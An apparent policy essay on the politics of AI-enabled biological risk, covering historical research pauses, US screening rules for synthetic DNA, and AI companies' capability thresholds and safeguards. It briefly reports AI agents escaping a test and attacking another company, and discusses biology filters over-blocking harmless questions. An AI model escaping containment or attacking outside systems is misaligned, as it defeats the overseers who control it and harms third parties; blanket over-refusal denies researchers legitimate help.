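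In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argued that business managers usually get the rules they want on subjects voters ignore. He studied company takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, a technical subject that few voters followed. Politicians relied on the managers' expertise, and managers lobbied hard because they had a lot to lose. Managers had less control over the rules on executive pay, an issue that angered voters. Safeguards for biological AI models look much more like takeover rules than pay rules, because they are technical and the companies know most about them.

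Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports that super PACs with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent more than $55 million on that year's races. (Super PACs are American campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums but can't give money directly to candidates.) In a poll, about three-quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received such help. The poll's sponsors included a group that wants strong AI rules, and voters who care more about other issues may not vote that way.

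Scientists lobby officials as companies do, and the Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute both paid for polls that help the case for safeguards. When an issue has low salience, officials hear mostly from people with a strong stake in the result, but neither side is guaranteed to win.

Voters have had more influence over data centers, the buildings that house the computers running AI. People can see them from the road and worry about their own water supplies and electricity bills. Around 60% of voters support limits on new data centers, according to an Associated Press poll quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, and they have become a prominent issue in major November 2026 races.

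William Lawrence won the Democratic nomination for a US House seat in Michigan partly by appealing to people's fears about data centers, Common Dreams reports. He later argued that even a 5% chance of "a bioweapon being set loose" was too great, and called for a pause on both AI models and data center construction. Fears about data centers can therefore help nominate a candidate who also worries about biological risk, but Lawrence's voters may not share that worry. Limiting new data centers would also not affect models that people can already download.

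Officials will be fairly free to decide most of the details. They may be less cautious than the public, since Lundgren and Tallberg found in an exploratory comparison that well-educated, well-paid managers and professionals preferred safety over innovation less strongly than other people did. But an official who takes the danger seriously can sometimes act without winning a public argument first, as the congressional aide in Nathan and Hyams' interviews did by changing a few words in a directive. Because so few people follow these details, a lobbyist might later persuade another aide to reverse such a change.

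## When have scientists and governments acted before a harm was visible?

Several of the people Nathan and Hyams interviewed expected reform only after a disaster. If they were right, public worry about AI-enabled biotechnology will achieve little until one happens. Biology is a good field for testing this. Scientists have twice stopped promising work because of a harm that nobody had yet seen, while governments have spent billions of dollars on biological defence after visible harms.

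### How disasters change politics

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or powerful symbol that pushes a problem onto the government's agenda. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, defined the term more strictly. Under his definition, quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It causes harm, or reveals possible harm, that is concentrated on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time.

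The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 led Congress to pass the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, after years of deadlock over oil spills. School shootings also draw intense attention but seldom change American law, partly because each side promotes its own account of the problem. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field, but this is still far from changing the law. According to DeLeo's team, one event is often not enough, and governments tend to act after several have exposed the same weakness.

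On this definition, a near miss can be a focusing event even if nobody is hurt. A pandemic fits it badly, because it spreads over months and across the world, and health officials know about it before the public does. A pandemic that someone caused with the help of AI would fit even worse if investigators needed a year to work out where it came from. Governments that wait for a disaster before learning about the risks of AI and biology may therefore draw lessons from it about something else.

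### Recombinant DNA, 1971–1977

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from an animal tumour virus into a common gut bacterium. He postponed the experiment after another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object. Within two years, new methods had made it much easier to create recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. Nobody had fallen ill, and the group acknowledged that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

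The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace it. They agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions for those judged riskier, and to forgo a few. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued similar guidelines in June 1976. According to ORF Middle East, a think tank, the Asilomar recommendations also influenced the system of biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide.

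Harvard, meanwhile, was planning a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments that NIH still allowed. Some of its biologists objected, and the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings in the summer of 1976. The city council halted such work for three months, later extended the halt, and appointed a board of residents that included a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead with somewhat stricter safeguards than NIH required, and the council put this into law the next month. The law covered everyone in the city, including institutions without federal money, which the NIH guidelines did not cover. The board is an example of citizens judging a technical risk, which Cremer and Kemp would like them to do more often.

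Critics have called Asilomar both too narrow and too cautious. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed the pause and scientists alone had lifted it. Most participants wanted to do the research, so they had an interest in writing rules they could accept before Congress wrote its own. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which left time to agree on laboratory safety. But at about the same time, the Soviet Union was secretly setting up a programme to use the new genetics for weapons, which guidelines written for careful scientists could not prevent.

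James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon regretted it and argued that the rules wasted time and money on an imaginary danger. The rules did delay some research. Stephen Hall recounts in *Invisible Frontiers* (1987) that a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its experiment to a British military laboratory in 1978 because it had no laboratory in the United States that met the rules. A rival team used synthetic DNA, which the rules did not cover, and succeeded first.

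NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special permission. Congress had debated several bills but passed none. Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA. The danger may always have been small, as most molecular biologists came to believe, or the precautions may have helped. Either way, the scientists had chosen a pause they could easily undo, as Collingridge later recommended. Cambridge doesn't seem to have suffered from its law, since it became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

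### Mirror bacteria, from 2024

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands, but life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist of the opposite forms. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that infect bacteria all depend on recognising the shapes of molecules, so scientists worry that they might not work against a mirror bacterium.

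In December 2024, 38 experts, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They said nobody should create these bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. A 299-page technical report set out the evidence for the warning. The experts thought the technology was at least a decade away, according to Chemistry World's *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts*.

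*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that scientists had warned of the danger of mirror bacteria in *Science* in 1992. Yet in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a team that hoped to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related work. No mirror bacterium harmed anyone between the two warnings, so a disaster can't explain why the second had more effect.

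Chemists had also made larger mirror molecules by then, so the danger was less remote. The people giving the warning now included scientists who had something to lose by it, which made it easier to believe. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of the four leaders of the $4 million project, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several others had once hoped to create mirror organisms. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* recounts that their enthusiasm faded when they discussed the plan with scientists in other fields.

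The scientists gave up the distant goal of creating a living mirror cell, but their livelihoods didn't depend on it. Mirror molecules may make longer-lasting medicines, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell, and the 38 experts saw few other benefits in creating one.

Several American funders have since said they will not pay for work aimed at mirror life, and a committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, has called for a worldwide moratorium. In July 2026, the US government barred federal funding for a broad class of dangerous experiments, which a footnote in the policy extends to the creation of mirror organisms (United States Government, 2026). No government had passed a law against creating them by September 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on a Chinese business news site. According to the US policy, stopping such work nationwide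 would need further legislation, because the policy doesn't bind private laboratories that take no federal money.

Ireland found no formal moratorium in February 2026, although Mint describes the result of the warning as a moratorium that has held. Some of the scientists who issued the warning believe nobody is trying to build a mirror bacterium anyway. Holding back is easy while building one is still impossible, but it will be harder once a laboratory could succeed or a company wants one of the intermediate steps. Scientists already disagree about parts of mirror cells that would make some medicines cheaper to produce but would also bring researchers closer to building a whole mirror organism.

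The science is also less settled than the headlines suggest. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who works on mirror molecules, supported caution but told Chemistry World he didn't expect anyone to make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future. Ireland reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but that it is less certain the bacteria could evade the immune system. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants researchers to test this with experiments that would not bring mirror life closer to being created.

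According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND argues that restrictions have to come before the first mirror organism is created, because nobody may be able to contain it afterwards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another think tank, prefers to start with voluntary promises and a code of conduct, and to regulate the underlying technologies later. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many scientists and officials at first thought self-regulation might be enough, but reacted very differently after she explained scenarios in which it could fail. This is one informal observation by someone who wants more action, but it suggests that officials can take a hypothetical harm seriously when someone describes it step by step.

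### Bird flu and the laboratory accidents, 2011–2014

The dispute over bird flu research began after the experiments were finished. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both with NIH money, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between mammals through the air. The natural virus rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it. The researchers said their work would help health officials recognise dangerous strains. Opponents feared an accident, or that someone would copy the method.

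A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details in December 2011. The next month 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause, which eventually lasted a year. These researchers mostly thought the work was safe and wanted time to persuade others, whereas Berg's group had paused to find out whether its work was safe. In March 2012 the board changed its mind, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. The journals published both in full that year.

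The government added some oversight in 2012 but kept funding such experiments until October 2014, when the White House paused funding for work that might make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous. The pause followed three accidents that came to light that summer. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) might have been exposed to live anthrax, forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a government storeroom, and the CDC disclosed that it had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Nobody fell ill, and none of the accidents involved the disputed experiments, but they were focusing events because they showed that even the best laboratories make mistakes.

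The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing such proposals one at a time. Officials then allowed both H5N1 teams to resume.

The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who has long opposed such experiments, says the policy of July 2026 would rule them out. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he notes that most of the policy's seven categories had appeared in an expert report in 2004, so officials had most of the list for 22 years before they turned it into a ban on funding. By then, Covid-19 had killed millions of people, and some politicians believed it had come from a laboratory.

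The ban also has drawbacks. The government suspended 40 projects in 2025, and 虎嗅网 reports that they remain suspended. About half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for tighter control of such research, said the new policy could prove too lax or too strict. Other specialists fear that the policy will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

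### The anthrax letters, 2001

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted anthrax to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The attack fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event almost perfectly because it was sudden and rare, it harmed identifiable people, and the public learned of it at nearly the same time as the government.

Experts had been warning of such an attack for years, and officials could draw antibiotics from the stockpile that President Clinton had started after reading *The Cobra Event*. But the government had spent much less on biodefence before the attack than it did afterwards. Ari Schuler of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center counted about half a billion dollars for civilian biodefence in the 2001 budget and $7.6 billion in the 2005 request. The 2005 figure included money for several years of medicine purchases. Congress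 also tightened the rules on who could keep dangerous organisms.

The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, far fewer than many attacks that changed nothing. A study by Graham, Keay and colleagues (2026), in *Biosecurity 2026*, found only 33 biological terrorist attacks and nine deaths worldwide between 1970 and 2019, and almost a third of those attacks took place in the United States in 2001. The government spent money in response to what the letters revealed about the next attack. But it was already prepared to spend after the hijackings of 11 September, only weeks earlier, so historians can't say how much it would have spent in response to the letters alone.

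The stockpile and the tighter rules lasted, but other parts of this response shrank. CDC grants that help state and local health departments prepare for emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002 to about $675 million in 2020, before adjusting for inflation.

The increase in US biodefence spending after the 2001 anthrax letters may also have added to the danger it was meant to reduce. It led to more laboratories and more people handling dangerous organisms, which created more chances for theft or for accidents like those of 2014. The FBI concluded that the letters were sent by Bruce Ivins, a scientist in the US Army's own biodefence programme, although a National Academies panel later said the scientific evidence alone could not prove it.

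### Covid-19 and the cycle of attention

The US response to Covid-19 suggests that deaths alone do not lead governments to make a lasting effort against future harm. The response was the largest of all. Congress approved $8.3 billion for health on 6 March 2020 and $2 trillion for economic relief three weeks later, about 240 times as much. But DeLeo and colleagues examined the 11 federal laws on Covid-19 that Congress had passed by that autumn and found that all dealt with the current emergency and none aimed to prevent another. They wrote during the pandemic, so they could not say what Congress would learn later.

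In response to COVID-19, Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemics in December 2022, but it did not provide the $88 billion over five years that President Biden had requested that year to prepare for future pandemics. By then, at least 26 states had limited the powers of public health officials, according to Kaiser Health News. Some people who had lived through lockdowns and school closures concluded that the government had done too much.

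In March 2026, specialists held a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. The summary by Buchanan, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Biosecurity 2026*, describes a "boom-and-bust cycle" of White House interest in biosecurity over nearly 30 years and six administrations. Attention and money rose after the anthrax letters, Ebola and Covid-19, then fell once each threat had passed. By then, the White House had stood down its central office for coordinating biosecurity, and the health department had ended 22 investments in mRNA vaccines, the technology behind the fastest-developed Covid-19 vaccines.

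Participants thought the main problem was carrying out plans, since successive strategies had listed similar priorities. Some also argued that President Donald Trump's administration had largely kept the existing strategy, although the same summary says policy was moving "in an entirely different direction". Both could be true if the strategy documents stayed in place but the staff and money did not. The summary gives no spending figures, and it reports the views of selected specialists, many of whom would benefit from steadier funding.

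Two episodes in the cycle suggest that governments don't always wait for a disaster before they act. The first boom began under Clinton, before any American had died in a biological terrorist attack. The second episode came in 2005. Bird flu had killed fewer than 80 people from 2003 through 2005, all of them in Asia, but President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic, and it provided $6.1 billion over the following months. Hurricane Katrina had just embarrassed Bush's government, which probably made preparation more attractive. DeLeo and colleagues found that eight more human cases of bird flu worldwide in a three-month period were associated with roughly a third more mentions of new diseases in the *Congressional Record*. Legislators can evidently react to a small number of deaths far away, at least if the deaths are real and scientists can count them.

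### What did early action depend on?

When scientists acted before a harm occurred, they mostly did so by stopping an activity, and officials followed with rules, whereas governments responding to harm mostly spent money. The three cases of restraint differ in ways that might explain why some went further than others.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Bird flu, 2012 and 2014 | Mirror bacteria, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
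| Did the researchers agree? | Mostly | No | Mostly |
| Had companies invested much? | No | No | No |
| What did researchers give up? | Months of work, then some freedom | Current projects | A distant goal |
| Was it clear what to stop? | Yes, two kinds of experiment | No | Yes, for a whole organism |

Trusted scientists took part in every case, so their involvement was not enough. They largely agreed in 1974 and 2024, but in the bird flu dispute officials heard from equally distinguished scientists on both sides. Low financial stakes were not enough either, because bird flu research had little commercial value and the dispute still lasted for years. Agreement may have depended on the other two conditions, since people more easily agree to stop something when they would give up little and everyone knows what they would be stopping.

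Mint lists five conditions for the restraint on mirror life: the field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had been invested, few people were involved, no country was racing to be first, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. It adds that the restraint might have failed without any one of them. That is plausible, but neither this case alone nor the three in the table can show which conditions were necessary. Even four conditions, each present or absent, make 16 combinations, and the table has only three cases.

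People also remember Asilomar because scientists acted. Ignored warnings are more easily forgotten, as the mirror-life warning of 1992 would have been if nobody had revived it. Researchers would need to collect many early warnings, including false alarms, before looking at what followed, to find out how often such warnings lead to action. The five cases here are also mainly American. South Korea greatly expanded its testing capacity after an outbreak in 2015 killed 38 people, and used it against Covid-19, so the rapid loss of interest that the Livermore group describes isn't inevitable.

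AI-enabled biotechnology as a whole meets few of Mint's conditions. Companies have invested heavily in it, and specialists at Livermore repeatedly warned against rules that would drive biotechnology firms abroad while China was advancing. A narrow part of it may be easier to restrain, as mirror bacteria were, though even there officials have so far mostly restricted laboratory work. Under the US policy of July 2026, purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, remains eligible for federal money unless it involves certain foreign countries, institutions or people.

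## What did governments and AI companies do between 2023 and 2026?

As far as anyone knows, nobody used AI to cause an epidemic between 2023 and 2026. The US government still wrote rules to address the danger, dropped or neglected most of them, and then began writing rules again. AI companies wrote rules for themselves that would take effect before anyone was hurt.

### The first federal rules

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised President Biden that they would test their most powerful models for dangers, including biological ones, before release. That October, Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and safety tests.

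Developers had to report a model if training it used more than a set amount of computing. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations for general models and 10²³, a thousandth as much, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Officials evidently thought a biological design tool could be dangerous with much less computing than a chatbot. The amount of computing is a crude measure of danger, but officials can know it before anyone tests or misuses the model.

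The order also told the White House science office to write rules for synthesis screening, the checks that makers of synthetic DNA and RNA run on buyers and their purchases. Many makers already did this voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists first made a working virus by chemical synthesis. It describes American policy since then as a series of reactive steps, although the companies that began screening were reacting to a scientific demonstration rather than an outbreak.

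The White House science office released its screening framework in April 2024. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US government's health preparedness agency, anyone who took federal money for life-science research would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA inside a laboratory), from suppliers that followed the framework. Attaching the rule to research grants let the White House act without Congress, but it left out buyers who took no federal money and made the rule easy for the next president to change.

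### A missing policy and a missing team

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In May he signed an order on the safety of biological research that gave officials until August to revise or replace the screening framework, but they finished 15 months late.

Many of the people who might have written the replacement had left. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, an August 2026 Washington Post investigation carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the White House biosecurity team had up to 30 people at the end of Biden's term and shrank rapidly under Trump. At times, nobody in the White House worked only on biosecurity, and the people filling in included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from RAND. This account comes from anonymous former officials, most of whom had worked for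 both presidents.

A White House official told the newspaper that Biden's screening policy had been inadequate and technically limited despite all the staff who worked on it, and that the administration was strengthening it. The official didn't address the questions about staffing. The criticism was partly fair, since suppliers had largely vouched for their own compliance, but it doesn't explain why the replacement took so long. In the meantime, laboratories and suppliers couldn't tell which rules would last.

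Part of the old framework was still due to take effect on 13 October 2026, when suppliers were to start looking for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, not only those that resemble something on a government list. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised. The change mattered because AI can produce designs that resemble nothing on a list. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported using AI to design digital versions of thousands of toxins that existing screening missed, and then patching the gaps.

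The administration talked openly about the danger during these months. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 included a section on biosecurity and called for stronger synthesis screening. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI system to check whether countries were complying. This was an ambitious promise, because the treaty has never had a verification system.

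Funding did not rise to support the Action Plan's biosecurity goals. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, praises the plan's attention to biosecurity but notes that the administration proposed cuts affecting the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which the plan relied on. The Council on Strategic Risks, another think tank, found that federal biosecurity spending peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in the first year of Trump's second term.

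Officials lacked staff, money and anyone with clear responsibility for the danger, which fits what Nathan and Hyams heard in their interviews. Ignorance at the top can hardly explain the neglect, since the president had named the danger in front of the world's leaders.

### Did hacking change the government's mind?

In spring 2026, new AI models proved able to break into computer networks. According to the Washington Post investigation, administration officials who had wanted to remove obstacles for the industry then began to favour government checks on models before release.

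The clearest result was an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. He had refused to sign an earlier version on 21 May because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The version he signed asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most advanced models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes this as a sharp change. The change was limited, however, because developers can decline, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* quotes a clause that rules out any mandatory licence or "preclearance".

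Concern about hacking seems to be the main reason for this order. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, a law firm's analysis, says that models that can find and exploit software flaws prompted it. The reviews also seem designed around hacking, since federal cybersecurity agencies run them, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). An agency that is good at finding software flaws may not notice that a model has become more capable in virology. In July the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2026), a group of former officials and other specialists, observed that no federal rule yet required developers to evaluate biological risk before releasing a model.

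Actual break-ins by AI systems had more effect than the systems' ability to commit them. Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test and attacked another company, and other developers disclosed similar incidents. In late September, Trump set up a task force on AI. By then, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News (2026), public concern about catastrophic risks from AI had become too great for the administration to ignore. Trump and the heads of leading AI companies also signed an accord on internal controls and independent assessments. It covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking but, much like the promises of July 2023, it isn't binding.

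Trump himself may not have become more worried. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that in mid-September, before he signed the accord, he told a technology conference that fears of AI taking over were "all a hoax". Either he changed his mind quickly or he signed in response to pressure.

It is less clear that the hacking scare explains what the government did about biology. Trump ordered the new screening policy in May 2025, a year before the scare, as part of an order on dangerous research. His administration has embraced the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a Chinese laboratory, which has nothing to do with AI. The same concern lay behind the July 2026 policy on high-risk experiments, although Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) shows that the policy also addresses AI. The White House had also emptied its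 pandemic office, and revived it in spring 2026 because Ebola was spreading in Africa.

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make synthesis screening compulsory. Leaders of American DNA-synthesis companies signed too, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a page by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), one of the organisers. This was an easy request for the AI companies, since the burden would fall mostly on another industry. The DNA makers had more at stake, but those that already pay for screening have good reason to want their competitors to pay as well.

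The best evidence that the hacking scare influenced the government's response to biological risk comes from OpenAI's warnings before and after it. In the summer of 2025, the company told the administration that its models were close to a "high" level of biological capability and invited more than 50 government experts to a meeting in San Francisco. The screening deadline passed a few weeks later without a new policy. A year later, after the hacking scare, OpenAI gave several briefings on biological risk to the White House and half a dozen agencies, and Politico reported a new White House initiative.

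Officials may have taken the biological warnings more seriously after similar warnings about hacking came true. But the models also became better at biology that year, which would have been a good reason for more briefings anyway. Nobody has published what officials thought before and after, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

Hacking may have drawn some attention to biology, but most of the attention stayed on hacking. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes a task-force meeting on 12 November 2026 that was mainly about getting banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report attacks. The federal cybersecurity agency had added more than 200 people and expected to add over 400 more, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. By contrast, Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get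 ahead of the next biological threat* was still calling in September 2026 for the White House to restore the capacity it had lost on biology.

### The new rules on synthetic DNA

The White House finally issued the replacement screening policy on 5 November 2026, two days after the midterm elections, so it can't have been an attempt to win votes in them. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how the policy differs from the 2024 framework.

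| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy from approved suppliers? | Recipients of federal life-science funding | The same |
| Who checks the suppliers? | Mostly the suppliers themselves | NIST tests screening systems and suppliers |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Covers their sale | Machines must also refuse jobs that a verified screening system has not authorised |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screening systems also report them directly to federal authorities |
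| Penalty for buyers | Funding depends on compliance | Immediate loss of funding, and up to five years without any more |

The White House official was right that the government could improve on Biden's policy. NTI, which has wanted stricter screening for years, calls the new system workable. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so universities have a strong reason to watch what their staff buy.

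*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, gives three American specialists' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt also welcomed the policy but thought some of its key terms were vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it applies only in the United States and that it encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to take back machines already in use. She also wanted more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would help in either a natural or a deliberate pandemic.

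The policy will take full effect in October 2027 if NIST can write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers. The policy makes all of this work "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubted that the money would arrive in time. The administration had already proposed cutting NIST's budget, even though the agency is responsible for the government's main biological safeguard.

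Private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. Some suppliers may screen all their customers for simplicity, but those with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. Only Congress can close this gap. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, from senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would require every company that sells to American customers to screen, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The House of Representatives also has a bipartisan bill.

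These accounts describe little opposition to compulsory screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the policy's momentum to bipartisan concern about national security, industry support, and biosecurity incidents. Yet the Senate bill did not advance between January and October 2026. Hopkins blames gridlock in Congress, and very few voters would notice if the bill died. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

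### Deciding in advance what counts as an alarm

Raj Panjabi, who led biosecurity work in Biden's White House, recalls learning in 2023 that bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi advised against it because officials had already agreed to define an emergency as sustained spread from person to person, and data from nearby hospitals showed no sign of that.

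*I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) argues that governments need similar triggers for AI and biology, each paired with an action. One such trigger is evidence that someone without advanced training has used AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert. Panjabi thinks AI has already passed some worrying thresholds, and that the government did not respond because nobody had decided what the response should be.

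Since 2023, AI companies have used capability thresholds, which are levels of measured AI ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. Staff test each new model before release, and if it reaches the threshold, or if they can't rule out that it has, the company applies protections it chose earlier. Thresholds suit a danger with no past cases because a company can act on a test result before anyone is harmed. Choosing the protections in advance also makes it harder for a company to dismiss the result once it has a finished product ready to sell.

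Anthropic first applied its stronger protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In a small trial by the company, people using the model wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people with only the internet. This was below the level Anthropic had associated with serious danger, and writing a plan is much easier than obtaining a weapon. But the company could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for stronger protections, so it added filters that check conversations for help with such weapons and made the model harder to steal.

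In July 2025, OpenAI similarly gave ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, a "High" rating in biology as a precaution. OpenAI defined "High" as being able to meaningfully help a beginner cause severe biological harm, but said it had no definite evidence that the model could do this.

Hong's trial that same summer found no clear benefit to beginners from AI models of that generation. A critic could reasonably say that both companies had raised a false alarm, though the trial was small and its results came out months after the companies had to decide. If they had waited for proof, they would have released those models with weaker protections before knowing whether stronger ones were needed.

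In September 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns significant help for people with basic technical skills. Panjabi writes that the company also disclosed five cases of biological misuse of its models and banned the accounts, but he points out that outsiders can't learn from such a disclosure how much the AI could have helped, which is the most important thing to know.

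### What the thresholds cost, and who enforces them

When attackers are rare, even a very accurate chatbot filter for dangerous biology questions will mostly block harmless ones. Suppose scientists and students ask a chatbot a million biology questions in a day, and people planning an attack ask ten. If the filter blocks 90% of the dangerous questions and 1% of the harmless ones, it will block nine dangerous questions and 10,000 harmless ones.

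Researchers complained that the biological restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful model were too strict, and the company loosened them in August 2026. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this was a sensible correction or a concession to customers. Companies can reduce the burden on legitimate researchers by giving vetted users a less restricted version, as OpenAI has offered to do for government officials working on biological defence. But a student or a scientist at a little-known institute may find it hard to get approved.

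The companies also write the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has an interest in finding it safe enough to sell. Both 2025 decisions went against that interest, but the companies could still sell the products with the required safeguards. A company would find it much harder to follow a threshold that required it to withhold its best model.

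Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it could not make its safeguards adequate, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections. The argument has some merit, since a pause by one company would not remove the danger. But it also means that the companies' promises are weakest under intense competition, when the public would most need them.

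OpenAI said in July 2026 that it had tested leading Chinese models, which anyone can download for free, and found that they lacked comparable safeguards. OpenAI competes with the companies that make these models, so someone independent should repeat the tests. If OpenAI is right, a person whom one chatbot refuses can use another.

### State, European and British rules

American states have begun to turn the companies' promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The law covers catastrophic risks from biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, from crimes committed autonomously by AI, and from loss of control of the AI. A model's help with a weapon counts only if it amounts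 to "expert-level assistance".

California's law doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk, so a company can comply by choosing a lenient threshold and keeping to it, although it must publish its reasons if it makes an important change. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers biological weapons in much the same way but gives companies less time to report an incident. Illinois has since passed a law on catastrophic AI harm.

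SB 53 also leaves out most biological design tools, which Biden's order had treated most strictly. The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever their purpose, and biological design tools usually use far fewer. These tools are the programs that worry specialists most in the long term. The legislators were thinking of large general models, which attract most of the companies, money and press coverage.

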